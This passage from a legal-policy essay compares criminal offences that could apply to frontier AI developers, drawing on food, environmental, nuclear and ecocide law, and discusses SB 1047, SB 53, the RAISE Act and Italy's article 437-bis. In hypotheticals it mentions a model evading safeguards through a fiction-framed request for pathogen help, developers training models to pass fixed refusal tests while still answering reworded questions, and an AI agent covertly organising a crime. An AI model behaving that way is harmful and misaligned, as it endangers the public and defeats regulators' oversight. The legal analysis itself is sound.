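The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a much larger company in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. Inspectors then found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the FDA wrote again. When inspectors returned in March 1972, some food was still contaminated. Park said he had given the job to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each.

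The Court upheld the convictions. It held that executives with authority over a problem must look for violations, correct them, and set up measures to prevent them. However, if an executive offers evidence of having been powerless to prevent or correct the violation, the prosecutor must prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt to secure a conviction. Delegating the work or not knowing about the violation does not count as being powerless.

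Prison sentences under this doctrine are rare and tend to follow actual harm. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company gave thousands of people salmonella. The company's owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty as responsible officers, although prosecutors did not claim they had known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

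The doctrine would cover an executive of a frontier developer who had seen only a reassuring summary, whereas the American knowing endangerment offences would not. If the company released a model without the required test, the chief executive could be guilty even if she believed her staff had run it. She might escape conviction if they had forged the results so well that no reasonable checks would have exposed them. Murphy's objection, though, gets stronger as the sentence gets longer. It may be acceptable to fine an executive $50 for failing to supervise a warehouse, but imprisoning one for ten years on the same basis would be hard to defend.

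### "Knowingly" and "wilfully" breaking a permit

Environmental permit crimes usually require some fault. The Clean Water Act makes it a crime to discharge pollutants into protected waters from a pipe or similar source without a permit, or in breach of one. A negligent violation carries up to one year in prison and a knowing violation up to three. Lying in reports the Act requires or tampering with monitoring equipment carries up to two years. The Act expressly covers responsible corporate officers. Hazardous waste law similarly applies to anyone who knowingly transports the waste to a site that lacks a permit.

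Courts have mostly held that "knowingly" does not require the defendant to have known about the permit. In *United States v. Weitzenhoff* (1993), two managers of a sewage plant in Honolulu had workers pump sludge into the ocean, mostly at night and past the point where the plant sampled its discharges. The managers said they thought the permit allowed it. An appeals court upheld their convictions because they knew what they were discharging, even if they did not know it was illegal. Some of the court's judges objected that this could make felons of people who had honestly misread a complicated permit.

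A mistake about the facts, however, can be a defence. In *United States v. Ahmad* (1996), a Texas petrol station owner pumped out a leaking tank and sent thousands of gallons of petrol into the sewers and a creek. He said he had thought it was water. An appeals court overturned his convictions because the jury instructions had not made clear that he was guilty only if he knew what he was discharging.

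"Wilfully" normally requires more. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about selling guns without a licence, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must have known his conduct was unlawful, though not which law it broke. But the word has no fixed meaning. In the Blankenship case, reckless disregard of mine safety standards was enough. Legislators who use the word in an AI law should therefore define it.

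The table shows how these rules would apply to a chief executive whose company releases a model without running a required test, if courts read an AI law as they read the Clean Water Act. They might not, because people who handle sewage or acid should expect strict regulation, and judges may not think the same of people who develop software.

| The chief executive's state of mind | Wilful breach (as in *Bryan*) | Knowing breach | Breach by a responsible officer |
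| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She knew the law required the test and cancelled it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She cancelled the test, unaware that the law required it | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| She wrongly believed that her staff had run the test | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she deliberately avoided the truth | Guilty, unless she was powerless to prevent the breach |

For a serious offence, "knowingly" seems the best of these. The few companies that train frontier models can afford lawyers, so ignorance of the law is a poor excuse. A conviction would still require that the executive knew nobody had run the test.

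### What makes these crimes enforceable

The main offences in the three fields differ mostly in the mental element and the people they cover.

| Field | Forbidden act | Mental element | Maximum prison term | Who can be charged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | Running a reactor without a licence | Wilful | 10 years | Anyone |
| Nuclear | Breaking a safety regulation | Wilful | 2 years | Anyone |
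| Nuclear | A breach that could have impaired a basic component | Knowing and wilful | 2 years | Staff of builders and suppliers |
| Food and drugs | Selling contaminated, mislabelled or unapproved products | None | 1 year | Companies and responsible individuals |
| Water pollution | Discharging without a permit or in breach of one | Negligence or knowledge | 1 year or 3 years | Companies and individuals, including responsible officers |

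All three fields have an agency that grants permission, inspectors, detailed rules, and a duty to report truthfully, and each of these makes a breach easier to prove. If a company needs a licence, officials know whom to watch, and operating without one is an obvious offence. Inspectors can compare a company's reports with what they find on site. Detailed rules give jurors something definite to check. The NRC asked about 69 particular nozzles, so the prosecution's expert could count how many were visible in the videos.

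The laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier AI model, although some proposals would require a licence. The closest thing to an inspector is probably the European Commission, which can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it and fine its provider. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, but mainly by agreement with the developers.

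The weakest part of these offences is the detailed rules they would enforce. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but a framework that promises only "appropriate" testing is hard to breach. A criminal offence would need a countable requirement, such as a set number of test attempts to get help with a pathogen from a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

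Rules on truthful reporting are more developed. California requires developers to report serious safety incidents and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The federal law used against Geisen would also cover a developer that knowingly lied to a federal agency about its test results, even if the testing was voluntary. But staying silent is generally not a crime under that law unless the developer had a duty to disclose. FirstEnergy had such a duty because the NRC had demanded answers, and NRC regulations required those answers to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

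### The objection that these crimes punish paperwork

A chief executive who skips a compulsory test might be convicted even if her model was harmless. Critics could fairly say that she was being punished for a paperwork failure, especially if nobody could show that the test would have found a problem.

But officials rely on such forms to detect danger because they cannot watch every reactor or model themselves. A Department of Justice official said after Geisen's conviction that the NRC's oversight depends on "honest and forthright information". At Davis-Besse, the false inspection figures were used directly to calculate that the reactor was safe.

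Honest letters would have revealed that nobody had properly examined most of the nozzles, which was reason enough to shut the reactor down and look, even though nobody at the plant knew about the hole. Similarly, a missing biological weapons test shows the regulator that the developer has not checked whether the model is dangerous, though the model may be safe.

Accurate paperwork helps only if officials read it correctly. An NRC task force found that the agency had failed to consider all the information available about Davis-Besse. The reply also justifies punishing only failures that could have affected a safety decision. The law used against Geisen already has this limit, because a false statement is a crime only if it is material. An AI offence with the same limit could cover skipped tests, faked results and concealed incidents, and leave late or incomplete forms to civil fines.

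## Broken procedures or dangerous acts as the crime in AI safety law

Prosecutors won convictions against the Davis-Besse engineers without proving how close the reactor had come to an accident, because the crime was misleading the regulator. An AI law could likewise punish procedural breaches, such as skipping a test, hiding an incident or releasing a model without a licence. It could also create a substantive risk offence, which would punish releasing a model that is too dangerous. Legislators in California and New York tried to ban such releases, but both attempts failed. Italy now has a crime that depends on danger, but it probably doesn't cover frontier models.

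### The cancelled test under two laws

Suppose one state makes it a crime to release a frontier model without a biological weapons test. Its neighbour has no testing rule but makes it a crime to recklessly release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass death.

In the state with the testing rule, the chief executive knows before the launch what the law requires. If she cancels the test, the prosecutor needs little more than the release date, the empty test log and her message ordering the cancellation. In the neighbouring state, she has to guess whether a jury would call the risk unreasonable. The prosecutor there needs experts on what the model could do, how likely someone was to misuse it and whether its benefits justified the danger. If she cancelled the test, the best evidence of what the model could do doesn't exist.

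The testing rule is easier to satisfy without making anyone safer. If the regulations listed 500 questions about pathogens and required the model to refuse 95 per cent of them, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions but still answer them when they are worded differently. A more honest developer might still run only the compulsory test, because a worrying result from a voluntary test could become evidence against the developer.

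Rules about technology also go out of date. Suppose the testing rule applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for the same level of ability by two-thirds each year. Two years later, an equally dangerous model would need about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and its developer could legally skip the test. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would have to notice the change in time. The neighbouring state's law would apply to the new model without amendment.

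The worst gap in the testing rule is that a developer can obey it and still knowingly release a dangerous model. Suppose the chief executive runs the test and the model passes. A week before the launch, an employee shows her that the model will guide a novice through making a pathogen if the request is presented as a scene from a novel. The chief executive releases the model anyway. She has committed no crime in the state with the testing rule. In the neighbouring state she faces a serious risk of conviction, because the employee's demonstration is good evidence both of the danger and of what she knew.

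A ban on dangerous releases works best against a developer who has looked for danger and found it, while a testing rule is most effective when the developer has refused to look.

### Bans on unreasonable risk in California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that contained both procedural requirements and a ban on dangerous acts. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, follow it and hire outside auditors. Even if they followed the protocol fully, they would have been barred from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

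The ban was civil, and its penalties partly depended on harm. The attorney general could seek the main fines only if a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. If the cancelled test had hurt nobody, the state would have needed to prove imminent danger, as prosecutors did in the W.R. Grace case. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing.

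The only crime in SB 1047 was procedural. Earlier versions required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener removed the perjury penalty in August 2024, after critics said it could send people to prison for honest mistakes. The objection was weak because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. A panel of experts he convened then recommended more transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach and left out the ban. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

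The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry lobbied hard against the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with wording modelled on SB 53, which she presented as a shared standard for New York and California. The new wording dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

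Neither history proves that a ban on unreasonable risk is unworkable. Newsom's published objections were mostly about which models the bill covered, and New York removed its ban largely to match SB 53, which had none. But the ban was easier to give up than the reporting duties. Developers had already promised to publish safety policies and could accept a law that held them to those promises, whereas a ban would have let a court overrule their judgement about their own product.

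| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main rule | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Follow a safety protocol; no release with an unreasonable risk | Civil |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Civil, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Replaced before taking effect | Follow a safety protocol; no deployment with an unreasonable risk | Civil, up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations |
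| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Civil, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Enacted in July 2026 | Similar to California's | Civil |
| US Senate bill S. 5616 | Lapsed in January 2025 | Federal review before deployment | Civil and criminal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced in September 2026 | No development of superintelligence | Criminal, up to 20 years in prison |

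SB 53 mostly requires developers to keep promises they wrote themselves. If the chief executive's company in the earlier example had published a framework that promised a biological weapons test before every release, cancelling the test would break the law. The fine could reach $1 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the $2 billion that the early release was worth.

### Licensing and a ban on superintelligence

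Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review the most powerful models before deployment, checking whether they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Under a licensing system like this, officials decide before the release whether the risk is acceptable, and a criminal court only has to decide whether the developer had permission. The trial is almost as simple as one for skipping a test, but the rule is still about danger, and officials can consider things that no checklist mentions. The regulator might refuse a licence because of the role-play problem even if the model had passed every compulsory test.

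However, the regulator can judge only what it sees. If the chief executive concealed the employee's demonstration and received a licence, she would have permission to release the model. Legislators would therefore need a separate crime of misleading the regulator, like the one Geisen was convicted of. They would also have to accept that the regulator will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and that a developer who told it the whole truth should not then be prosecuted.

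The offence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much blunter. It depends on what a developer is building and requires neither a missed procedural step nor proof of danger in the particular case. This makes it a kind of abstract endangerment offence, like a ban on building a private nuclear weapon.

The bill also covers attempts, which matters more here than in most criminal law. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters fear, prosecuting a developer only after it had built the system would be too late. Intent may also be easier to prove than it would be for an AI disaster that nobody wanted, since Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and other companies have described superintelligence as their aim. A developer could change how it describes its work, so a court would have to look at what its researchers were trying to make.

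Such an offence relies heavily on its definition of superintelligence. Developers improve their models gradually, so a 20-year sentence might depend on whether a developer was aiming for a system slightly above or slightly below the legal threshold. The offence also wouldn't cover the cancelled test unless the untested model was superintelligent, though a model could help someone make a pathogen without outperforming humans at everything.

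### Italy's article 437-bis

Italy has gone further than the American states by enacting a crime with a prison sentence. In September 2025 its parliament told the government to create offences for omitting safety measures in AI systems. The government did so in Legislative Decree 160/2026, which added article 437-bis to the Penal Code and has been in force since 30 September 2026. In its submission to parliament on the draft, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), Meta noted that Denmark was then the only other EU country with criminal provisions on the subject, and that these imposed only fines.

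The new article follows article 437, an older crime of failing to install equipment that prevents accidents at work. The government's explanatory report on the draft, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), points out the similarity. To convict someone under the main offence, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- the AI system was "high-risk", a category defined by the EU's AI Act
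- the defendant, while designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using it, omitted technical measures suitable to prevent malfunctions or alterations, or omitted human oversight
- the omission caused a concrete danger to people's lives or safety or to the security of the State
- the defendant acted with intent or gross negligence.

Intent is broader in Italian law than in the Model Penal Code because it can include foreseeing a result as a real possibility and accepting it. The executive who wrote "10 per cent" in her diary might therefore have acted intentionally. If not, she could still be grossly negligent. The draft reduced the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, so a five-year maximum would fall to just over four years at most. The government took this standard from a 2017 law on medical negligence because it did not want to criminalise every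 departure from technical standards that change quickly.

The prison terms seem to have changed before the decree was published. The June draft set one to five years for endangering an individual's life or safety, and two to eight years for endangering public safety or the security of the State. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the version in the official gazette reserves the higher range for danger to the State. Studio Cataldi's *IA* describes the increase in the same way. If these accounts are right, a missing safeguard that endangers a whole city carries the same five-year maximum as one that endangers a single patient, unless it also threatens the State. An engineered pandemic probably would threaten the State, but legislators worried about mass death would do better to name that danger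 in the offence.

A separate offence covers outsiders who create danger by tampering with a high-risk system. It carries two to six years in prison, or three to ten in the most serious cases. Meta told parliament that people who omitted safeguards could face ten years, but in the government's report that maximum applies to tampering.

A company can also be liable if someone in the business commits the crime in the company's interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* suggests that saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner would count as an advantage, and cancelling a test because the model is late does both. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, adds that a company can be liable even if nobody can identify the individual who committed the crime, which matters when several teams each thought another team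 was responsible.

The maximum fine is small, though, at about €1.5 million. Italian courts calculate company fines in units worth between about €258 and €1,549, and this offence carries 600 to 1,000 units. Courts can also confiscate the company's profit from the crime, ban it from advertising or from government contracts, and suspend permits connected with the offence. The government chose not to let them shut the business down.

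### Whether the Italian crime covers frontier models

The Senato della Repubblica's text takes its definitions from the AI Act, which distinguishes "high-risk AI systems" from "general-purpose AI models". A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use. Rinaldini explains that the category includes safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, hiring, policing and the courts. The list does not include releasing a general-purpose model to the public, even if the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

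Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered models based on their size, regardless of the setting in which they were used. Article 437-bis applies based on the setting instead, so it can fail to cover a model that is dangerous because anyone can use it for anything.

A frontier model can still become part of a high-risk system. If an electricity company lets one control part of the grid without supervision, and the model nearly causes a blackout at several hospitals, the people who decided against human oversight could face prosecution. The model's developer has a better defence, because under the AI Act a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose normally becomes the provider of the resulting system and takes on the provider's duties. A developer that had marketed its model specifically for power grids would be much more exposed to prosecution.

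The chief executive who cancelled the biological weapons test would probably escape liability for two further reasons, even if an Italian court somehow classed her model as high-risk. First, the article covers measures that prevent "malfunctions or alterations", and a model that answers a terrorist's question accurately is arguably working as designed. A prosecutor could reply that a model trained to refuse such questions malfunctions when it answers one, but this argument is weaker if she never trained it to refuse. Second, a test doesn't itself prevent a malfunction, so the prosecutor would have to argue that it was a necessary part of the safeguards.

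Meta raised a related objection to the draft, arguing that a developer cannot foresee the practically unlimited ways a malicious person might use a general-purpose system, and that the blame belongs to that person. This defence is too broad for frontier developers. They can't foresee every misuse, but several test whether their systems can help with biological weapons because they foresee that misuse.

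The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers who breach these duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cancelling the test could therefore lead to a large fine from the Commission, but probably not to a prison sentence in Italy.

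### Procedural or substantive?

It is unclear whether article 437-bis requires a breach of some other rule as well as danger. In the draft wording that Meta quotes, the defendant must omit safety measures "previste" (provided for or prescribed) for high-risk systems. NT+ Diritto uses the same word for the published offence. If it means measures that the AI Act prescribes, the crime requires both a procedural breach and a danger. It would also cover little conduct until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed the relevant duties until then.

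If the word is looser than that, judges will decide for themselves which measures a developer should have taken. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI*, an article on the draft, expects them to have this discretion and to ask whether the missing measure was suited to preventing typical malfunctions, not just the one that occurred. To decide how serious the negligence was, they might look at the defendant's role, the testing and how new the technology was. The offence would then be substantive, and a developer who did everything the AI Act requires could still commit it by leaving out an obviously necessary safeguard.

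That flexibility is useful against companies that follow procedures only for show, but companies complain that the article is unclear. Meta objected that a company could comply fully with the AI Act, obtain its certification and still face prosecution in Italy. It asked parliament to make the offence require a breach of a specific AI Act duty that applied to the defendant. The change would have made the law more predictable, but it would also have protected the executive who passed the compulsory test and then ignored the employee's demonstration.

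The requirement of concrete danger limits the offence, which Rinaldini welcomes because a company then doesn't commit a crime every time it fails to follow a procedure. But the requirement also brings back the problem with ending 1 of the original example, in which nothing happens after the release and nobody ever learns whether anyone was in danger.

### Offences that need no proof of danger

Sachoulidou considers abstract endangerment offences as a way to deal with AI. A legislature could make it a crime to put an AI system on the market without specified safety measures, whether or not the system went on to endanger anyone. A court would look only at what the company did before release. This could spare prosecutors from having to prove that a human error caused the harm and that someone could have foreseen it, which are the two hardest things to establish about a system that learns.

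She also has doubts about abstract endangerment offences. European criminal lawyers generally regard punishment as a last resort, and these offences punish conduct far removed from any injury. They can make criminals of people whose systems were safe and discourage useful work. If a regulator can already fine the company or take its product off the market, a criminal offence may add little. Legislators also have to know which safety measures matter, and with a new technology they may not.

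These doubts are strongest for ordinary AI products. A regulator can withdraw a faulty recruitment tool after a few complaints and compensate the applicants, but it can't withdraw a pathogen or a model whose weights thousands of people have already copied. Very few people would risk prosecution, too, if the law covered only a few frontier developers and a short list of tests. Choosing the right tests would still be difficult, and if the legislature chose badly, people could face prison for skipping something useless.

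*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues for strict liability crimes. The argument is easiest to accept when an AI agent organises a crime on its own. The agent might hire one person to collect a parcel, another to rent a laboratory and a third to mix chemicals, without telling any of them what the others are doing. The helpers may be innocent, and the developer didn't want the crime and may not have foreseen it. If the law requires a guilty mind, the whole scheme could go unpunished.

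Strict liability suits some forbidden acts much better than others. It is fairly reasonable to hold a chief executive responsible if her staff didn't run a compulsory test, because she can always find out whether they did. But if releasing a dangerous model were a strict liability crime, she could run every known test, get reassuring results and still be guilty, because she can't always find out whether a model will turn out to be dangerous. The threat of punishment couldn't make her test any more carefully, so she would have to either withhold the model or release it and risk conviction.

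Rinaldini has a similar fear about the gross negligence version of article 437-bis. She argues that if Italian judges found gross negligence too readily, the offence would in effect become one of strict liability, and the most cautious companies might leave the market. A strict liability offence of skipping a test would avoid that problem, but it should carry only a fine or a short sentence, as in American food law.

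### Requiring a breach, a danger or both

Legislators can also combine the two approaches, most simply by making it a crime to break a safety rule and thereby endanger people. American hazardous waste law has this structure, and so does article 437-bis if the missing measures must be ones that the AI Act prescribes. The table compares this hybrid with the two simpler offences, on the assumption that the danger offences require recklessness and that the executive in the second row knew enough to be reckless.

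| What the chief executive does | Crime of breaking the testing rule | Crime of dangerous release | Crime requiring both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancels the test and releases a harmless model | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Cancels the test and releases a dangerous model | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Passes the test, learns that the model is dangerous and releases it | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
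| Passes the test and releases a dangerous model that everyone reasonably thinks is safe | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The hybrid offence is the fairest to defendants. Nobody goes to prison just for a missing form, and people don't have to guess what a jury will think of a risk, because following the rules is a complete defence. It also applies to the fewest people, because the prosecutor has to prove both the breach and the danger in every case. An executive who follows the rules is not guilty even if she knows that her model is dangerous despite its test result.

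Requiring proof of danger also weakens the deterrent against cancelling a test. In the earlier example, an offence with a one-year sentence and a 30 per cent chance of punishment produced an expected penalty of about 110 days. If only one untested model in ten turns out to be dangerous and the law punishes only those releases, the expected penalty falls to 11 days. A ten-year sentence would restore the 110 days if the chance of punishment for a dangerous release stayed at 30 per cent, but that chance would be lower because danger is harder to prove than a missing test.

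Two separate offences with different sentences would cover more cases than either one alone. Knowingly releasing a frontier model without a compulsory test could carry up to a year or two in prison, whether or not the model was dangerous. Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe could carry a much longer sentence, whether or not the developer had broken a procedural rule. The executive who cancelled the test would face the lesser charge in every case, and the more serious one if the prosecutor could show what the model was able to do. Australia's work safety law similarly grades its offences by seriousness, though the least serious is an ordinary breach of duty, punishable only by a fine.

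Under the more serious offence, a careful developer might still worry that a jury would disagree with its judgement. Legislators could reduce this worry by making compliance a defence unless the developer had information that the regulator lacked. An executive who ran the required tests, disclosed everything and received approval would be protected even if the model later proved dangerous, but one who hid the employee's demonstration would not. This rule would also encourage developers to show worrying results to the regulator, whereas a complete defence for passing the test would encourage them to withhold those results.

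## Ecocide and an international crime of creating catastrophic risk

Every offence described so far exists only in national law or the shared rules of the EU, but an engineered pathogen would cross borders within days. Campaigners against environmental destruction face a similar problem and have proposed an international crime called *ecocide*, which would be complete before any damage occurred.

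The American biologist Arthur Galston used the word "ecocide" in 1970. Others had used his research on a plant chemical to develop Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam (Opinio Juris, *A Tale of Two Definitions*, 2023). In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, asked twelve lawyers to write a legal definition of the crime. This Independent Expert Panel wanted states to add ecocide to the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court already tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

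### The definition, word by word

Under the Panel's definition, published in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), a person commits ecocide through "unlawful or wanton acts" if they know of a "substantial likelihood" that those acts will cause severe environmental damage that is either widespread or long-term.

Suppose a mining company keeps toxic sludge behind an old dam above a river. Engineers tell the mine's director that the dam will probably burst in the next rainy season, and he keeps adding sludge.

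- "Acts" include omissions, and several can count together. The director's failure to repair the dam would be enough.
- "Unlawful" covers breaches of national as well as international law. If his permit limits the level of the sludge and he exceeds it, he has acted unlawfully.
- "Wanton" is the alternative to "unlawful", for a director who has broken no rule. It requires reckless disregard for damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
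- "Knowledge" of a substantial likelihood means that the director must be aware of the danger. The engineers' warning would help prove this.
- "Severe" damage involves very serious harm to any element of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
- "Widespread" damage extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem or species or a large number of people.
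- "Long-term" damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time. Prosecutors would not have to wait and see.
- The "environment" is the whole earth, including its air, water, ice and living things, plus outer space.

The Panel called ecocide a crime of endangerment and attached guilt to creating a dangerous situation, "rather than to a particular outcome". The director is therefore guilty even if the rains are light and the dam holds.

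The Rome Statute normally requires a defendant to mean to cause a result or to be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Most judges and commentators take "will follow" to mean near certainty. The Panel considered this standard too narrow for ecocide and chose a form of recklessness instead.

The Panel's best precedent is the war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive environmental damage. Guilt depends on what the attacker expected. The Panel also cited genocide, because the targeted group need not be destroyed. But a person guilty of genocide is trying to destroy a group, so the crime is more like an attempt than endangerment. Even the war crime requires knowledge that the attack "will" cause the damage, so the Panel was asking states to go further than they had before.

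### Weighing benefits against damage

The Panel included the word "wanton" because people sometimes do severe environmental damage for good reasons. Its examples are housing developments and transport links. If the offence did not require weighing the damage against the benefits, a minister who approved a necessary railway through a wetland might be guilty of ecocide.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, objected soon after the definition was published that its weighing of damage against benefits was an anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis, which would excuse destroying an ecosystem if people gained enough from it. The definition also leaves open whose expectations count, so a director who honestly but foolishly expected enormous benefits could argue that the damage never looked excessive to him.

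Another oddity is that the weighing applies only to lawful acts. If the railway's builders broke a minor national rule and knew that severe damage was likely, they could not cite the railway's benefits in their defence under the current text. The same project could therefore be ecocide in one country and legal in a neighbouring one. Opinio Juris lists four elements that need strengthening: "wanton", lawfulness, the endangerment approach, and the lack of a list of underlying crimes. *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) is a debate on whether the definition is too broad and too vague, and on what it leaves out.

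### Where ecocide stands in 2026

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of Congo later supported them. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority of the member states and then ratification. According to The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court*, the working group on amendments spent much of 2025 on the crime of aggression. Ecocide was still a proposal in November 2026.

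Belgium's parliament adopted an ecocide offence in February 2024, and it came into force on 1 September 2026 as part of a new penal code. *Le crime d'écocide* (Simons, 2024), a presentation for the Belgian justice ministry, gives definitions of severe, widespread and long-term damage that closely follow the Panel's. But Belgium made two large changes by requiring that the damage meet all three criteria at once and that it actually happen. Norton Rose Fulbright translates the offence as an illegal act "causing" such damage.

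The Belgian offence is also narrow because the country's regions control most environmental policy. After objections from the Council of State, which advises on draft laws, the government limited the offence mainly to radiation and radioactive waste, Belgian waters, and places outside the regions' control, such as Antarctica. It would not normally cover, for example, a factory that poisoned a river in Wallonia.

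EU Directive 2024/1203 has two tiers of offences. The first contains twenty offences, each involving a breach of environmental law, and some do not require damage. For example, the directive makes it an offence to mishandle mercury in breach of EU rules if doing so "causes or is likely to cause" death, serious injury or substantial environmental damage. The second tier consists of *qualified offences*. *Articulating Ecocide and Qualified Environmental Offences under the Environmental Crime Directive* (International Law Blog, 2024) describes these as first-tier offences whose effects are particularly severe, so the second tier in effect treats severe harm as an aggravating factor. According to the directive's introduction, qualified offences can include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'".

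| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must damage occur? | Maximum prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ecocide at the ICC | Proposed | No | 30 years, or life in extreme cases, under the court's general rules |
| Belgian ecocide offence | In force | Yes | 20 years |
| EU directive, first tier | States had to adopt it by May 2026 | Not always | States must allow up to 5 years for most offences |
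| EU directive, qualified offences | States had to adopt it by May 2026 | Yes | States must allow at least 8 years |
| Council of Europe convention's particularly serious offence | Open for signature since December 2025 | Yes | Left to each state |

Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Mauritius also created an ecocide offence in April 2026 and that Croatia's government sent one to parliament in September. But the governments behind the European measures in the table were more willing to adopt the Panel's vocabulary than its central idea, and they kept long prison sentences for people who had actually caused the damage.

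### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an international endangerment crime four years before the Panel did. *Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon, 2017) defines the crime, *postericide*, as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Such conduct creates or worsens what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could wipe out humanity if it continued.

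In one of McKinnon's imagined cases, an energy company cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Governments come to rely on the cooling and are slow to cut emissions. Fifty years later the company collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise rapidly by several degrees. She also lists AI among the technologies that could go disastrously wrong, but does not discuss it in detail.

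She argues that institutions governing such dangers must act well before any harm occurs, because there might be no working courts afterwards, as Weil noted of lawsuits. She also thinks creating the danger is wrong in itself, because people's rights are worth little if they cannot rely on keeping them. Someone who makes near extinction much more likely damages the security of everyone alive and of people not yet born.

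She models the offence on drunk driving, the standard example of abstract endangerment. She calls postericide an inchoate offence, but the label fits badly because a reckless offender is not trying to cause extinction.

Legislators can set an alcohol limit for drivers because they have records of crashes at different blood alcohol levels, but nobody has comparable records for human extinction, which seriously weakens the comparison. A legislature could still ban a type of conduct on the basis of theory and experiments, but defendants would have much more room to dispute that their conduct was of a dangerous type.

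McKinnon partly answers this with a test from the philosopher Henry Shue. Society can ignore the exact probability of a loss if the loss would be massive, prevention would not cost too much, and the likelihood is significant because the mechanism is well understood and the conditions for it are building up. Climate change fits this test well, but AI risks vary in how well they fit. Scientists understand how a pathogen spreads, so the risk from a model that helps people make one might pass. They disagree much more about how an AI system could escape human control and kill everyone, and McKinnon puts AI in a category of dangers for which there is less evidence and theory.

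Some theories of international criminal law would also exclude postericide. The philosopher Larry May thinks that an act should normally count as an international crime only if it targets people because they belong to a group, such as an ethnic or religious one, whereas postericide endangers everybody. McKinnon replies that a serious violation of basic rights is no less serious when the victims have only their humanity in common, which seems right.

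She takes two practical objections more seriously. A crime aimed at very powerful people might weaken an already fragile international court. It might also encourage those people to hide what they were doing, which could increase the danger. Concealment would be an acute problem in AI, where a developer can keep a model and its test results entirely on its own computers. An international crime would therefore need national rules on testing and reporting to support it.

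### The ecocide definition redrafted for AI

The nearest existing proposal for dangerous technology is probably in *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, which argues for a crime of *omnicide*, the intentional destruction of humanity, because new technologies could put that power in many hands. It would suit a doomsday cult better than a careless company. As a thought experiment, the Panel's text could instead become:

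> A person creates catastrophic risk by unlawfully or wantonly developing, releasing or operating an AI system, knowing that there is a substantial likelihood that this will cause or materially enable the deaths of 10,000 or more people.

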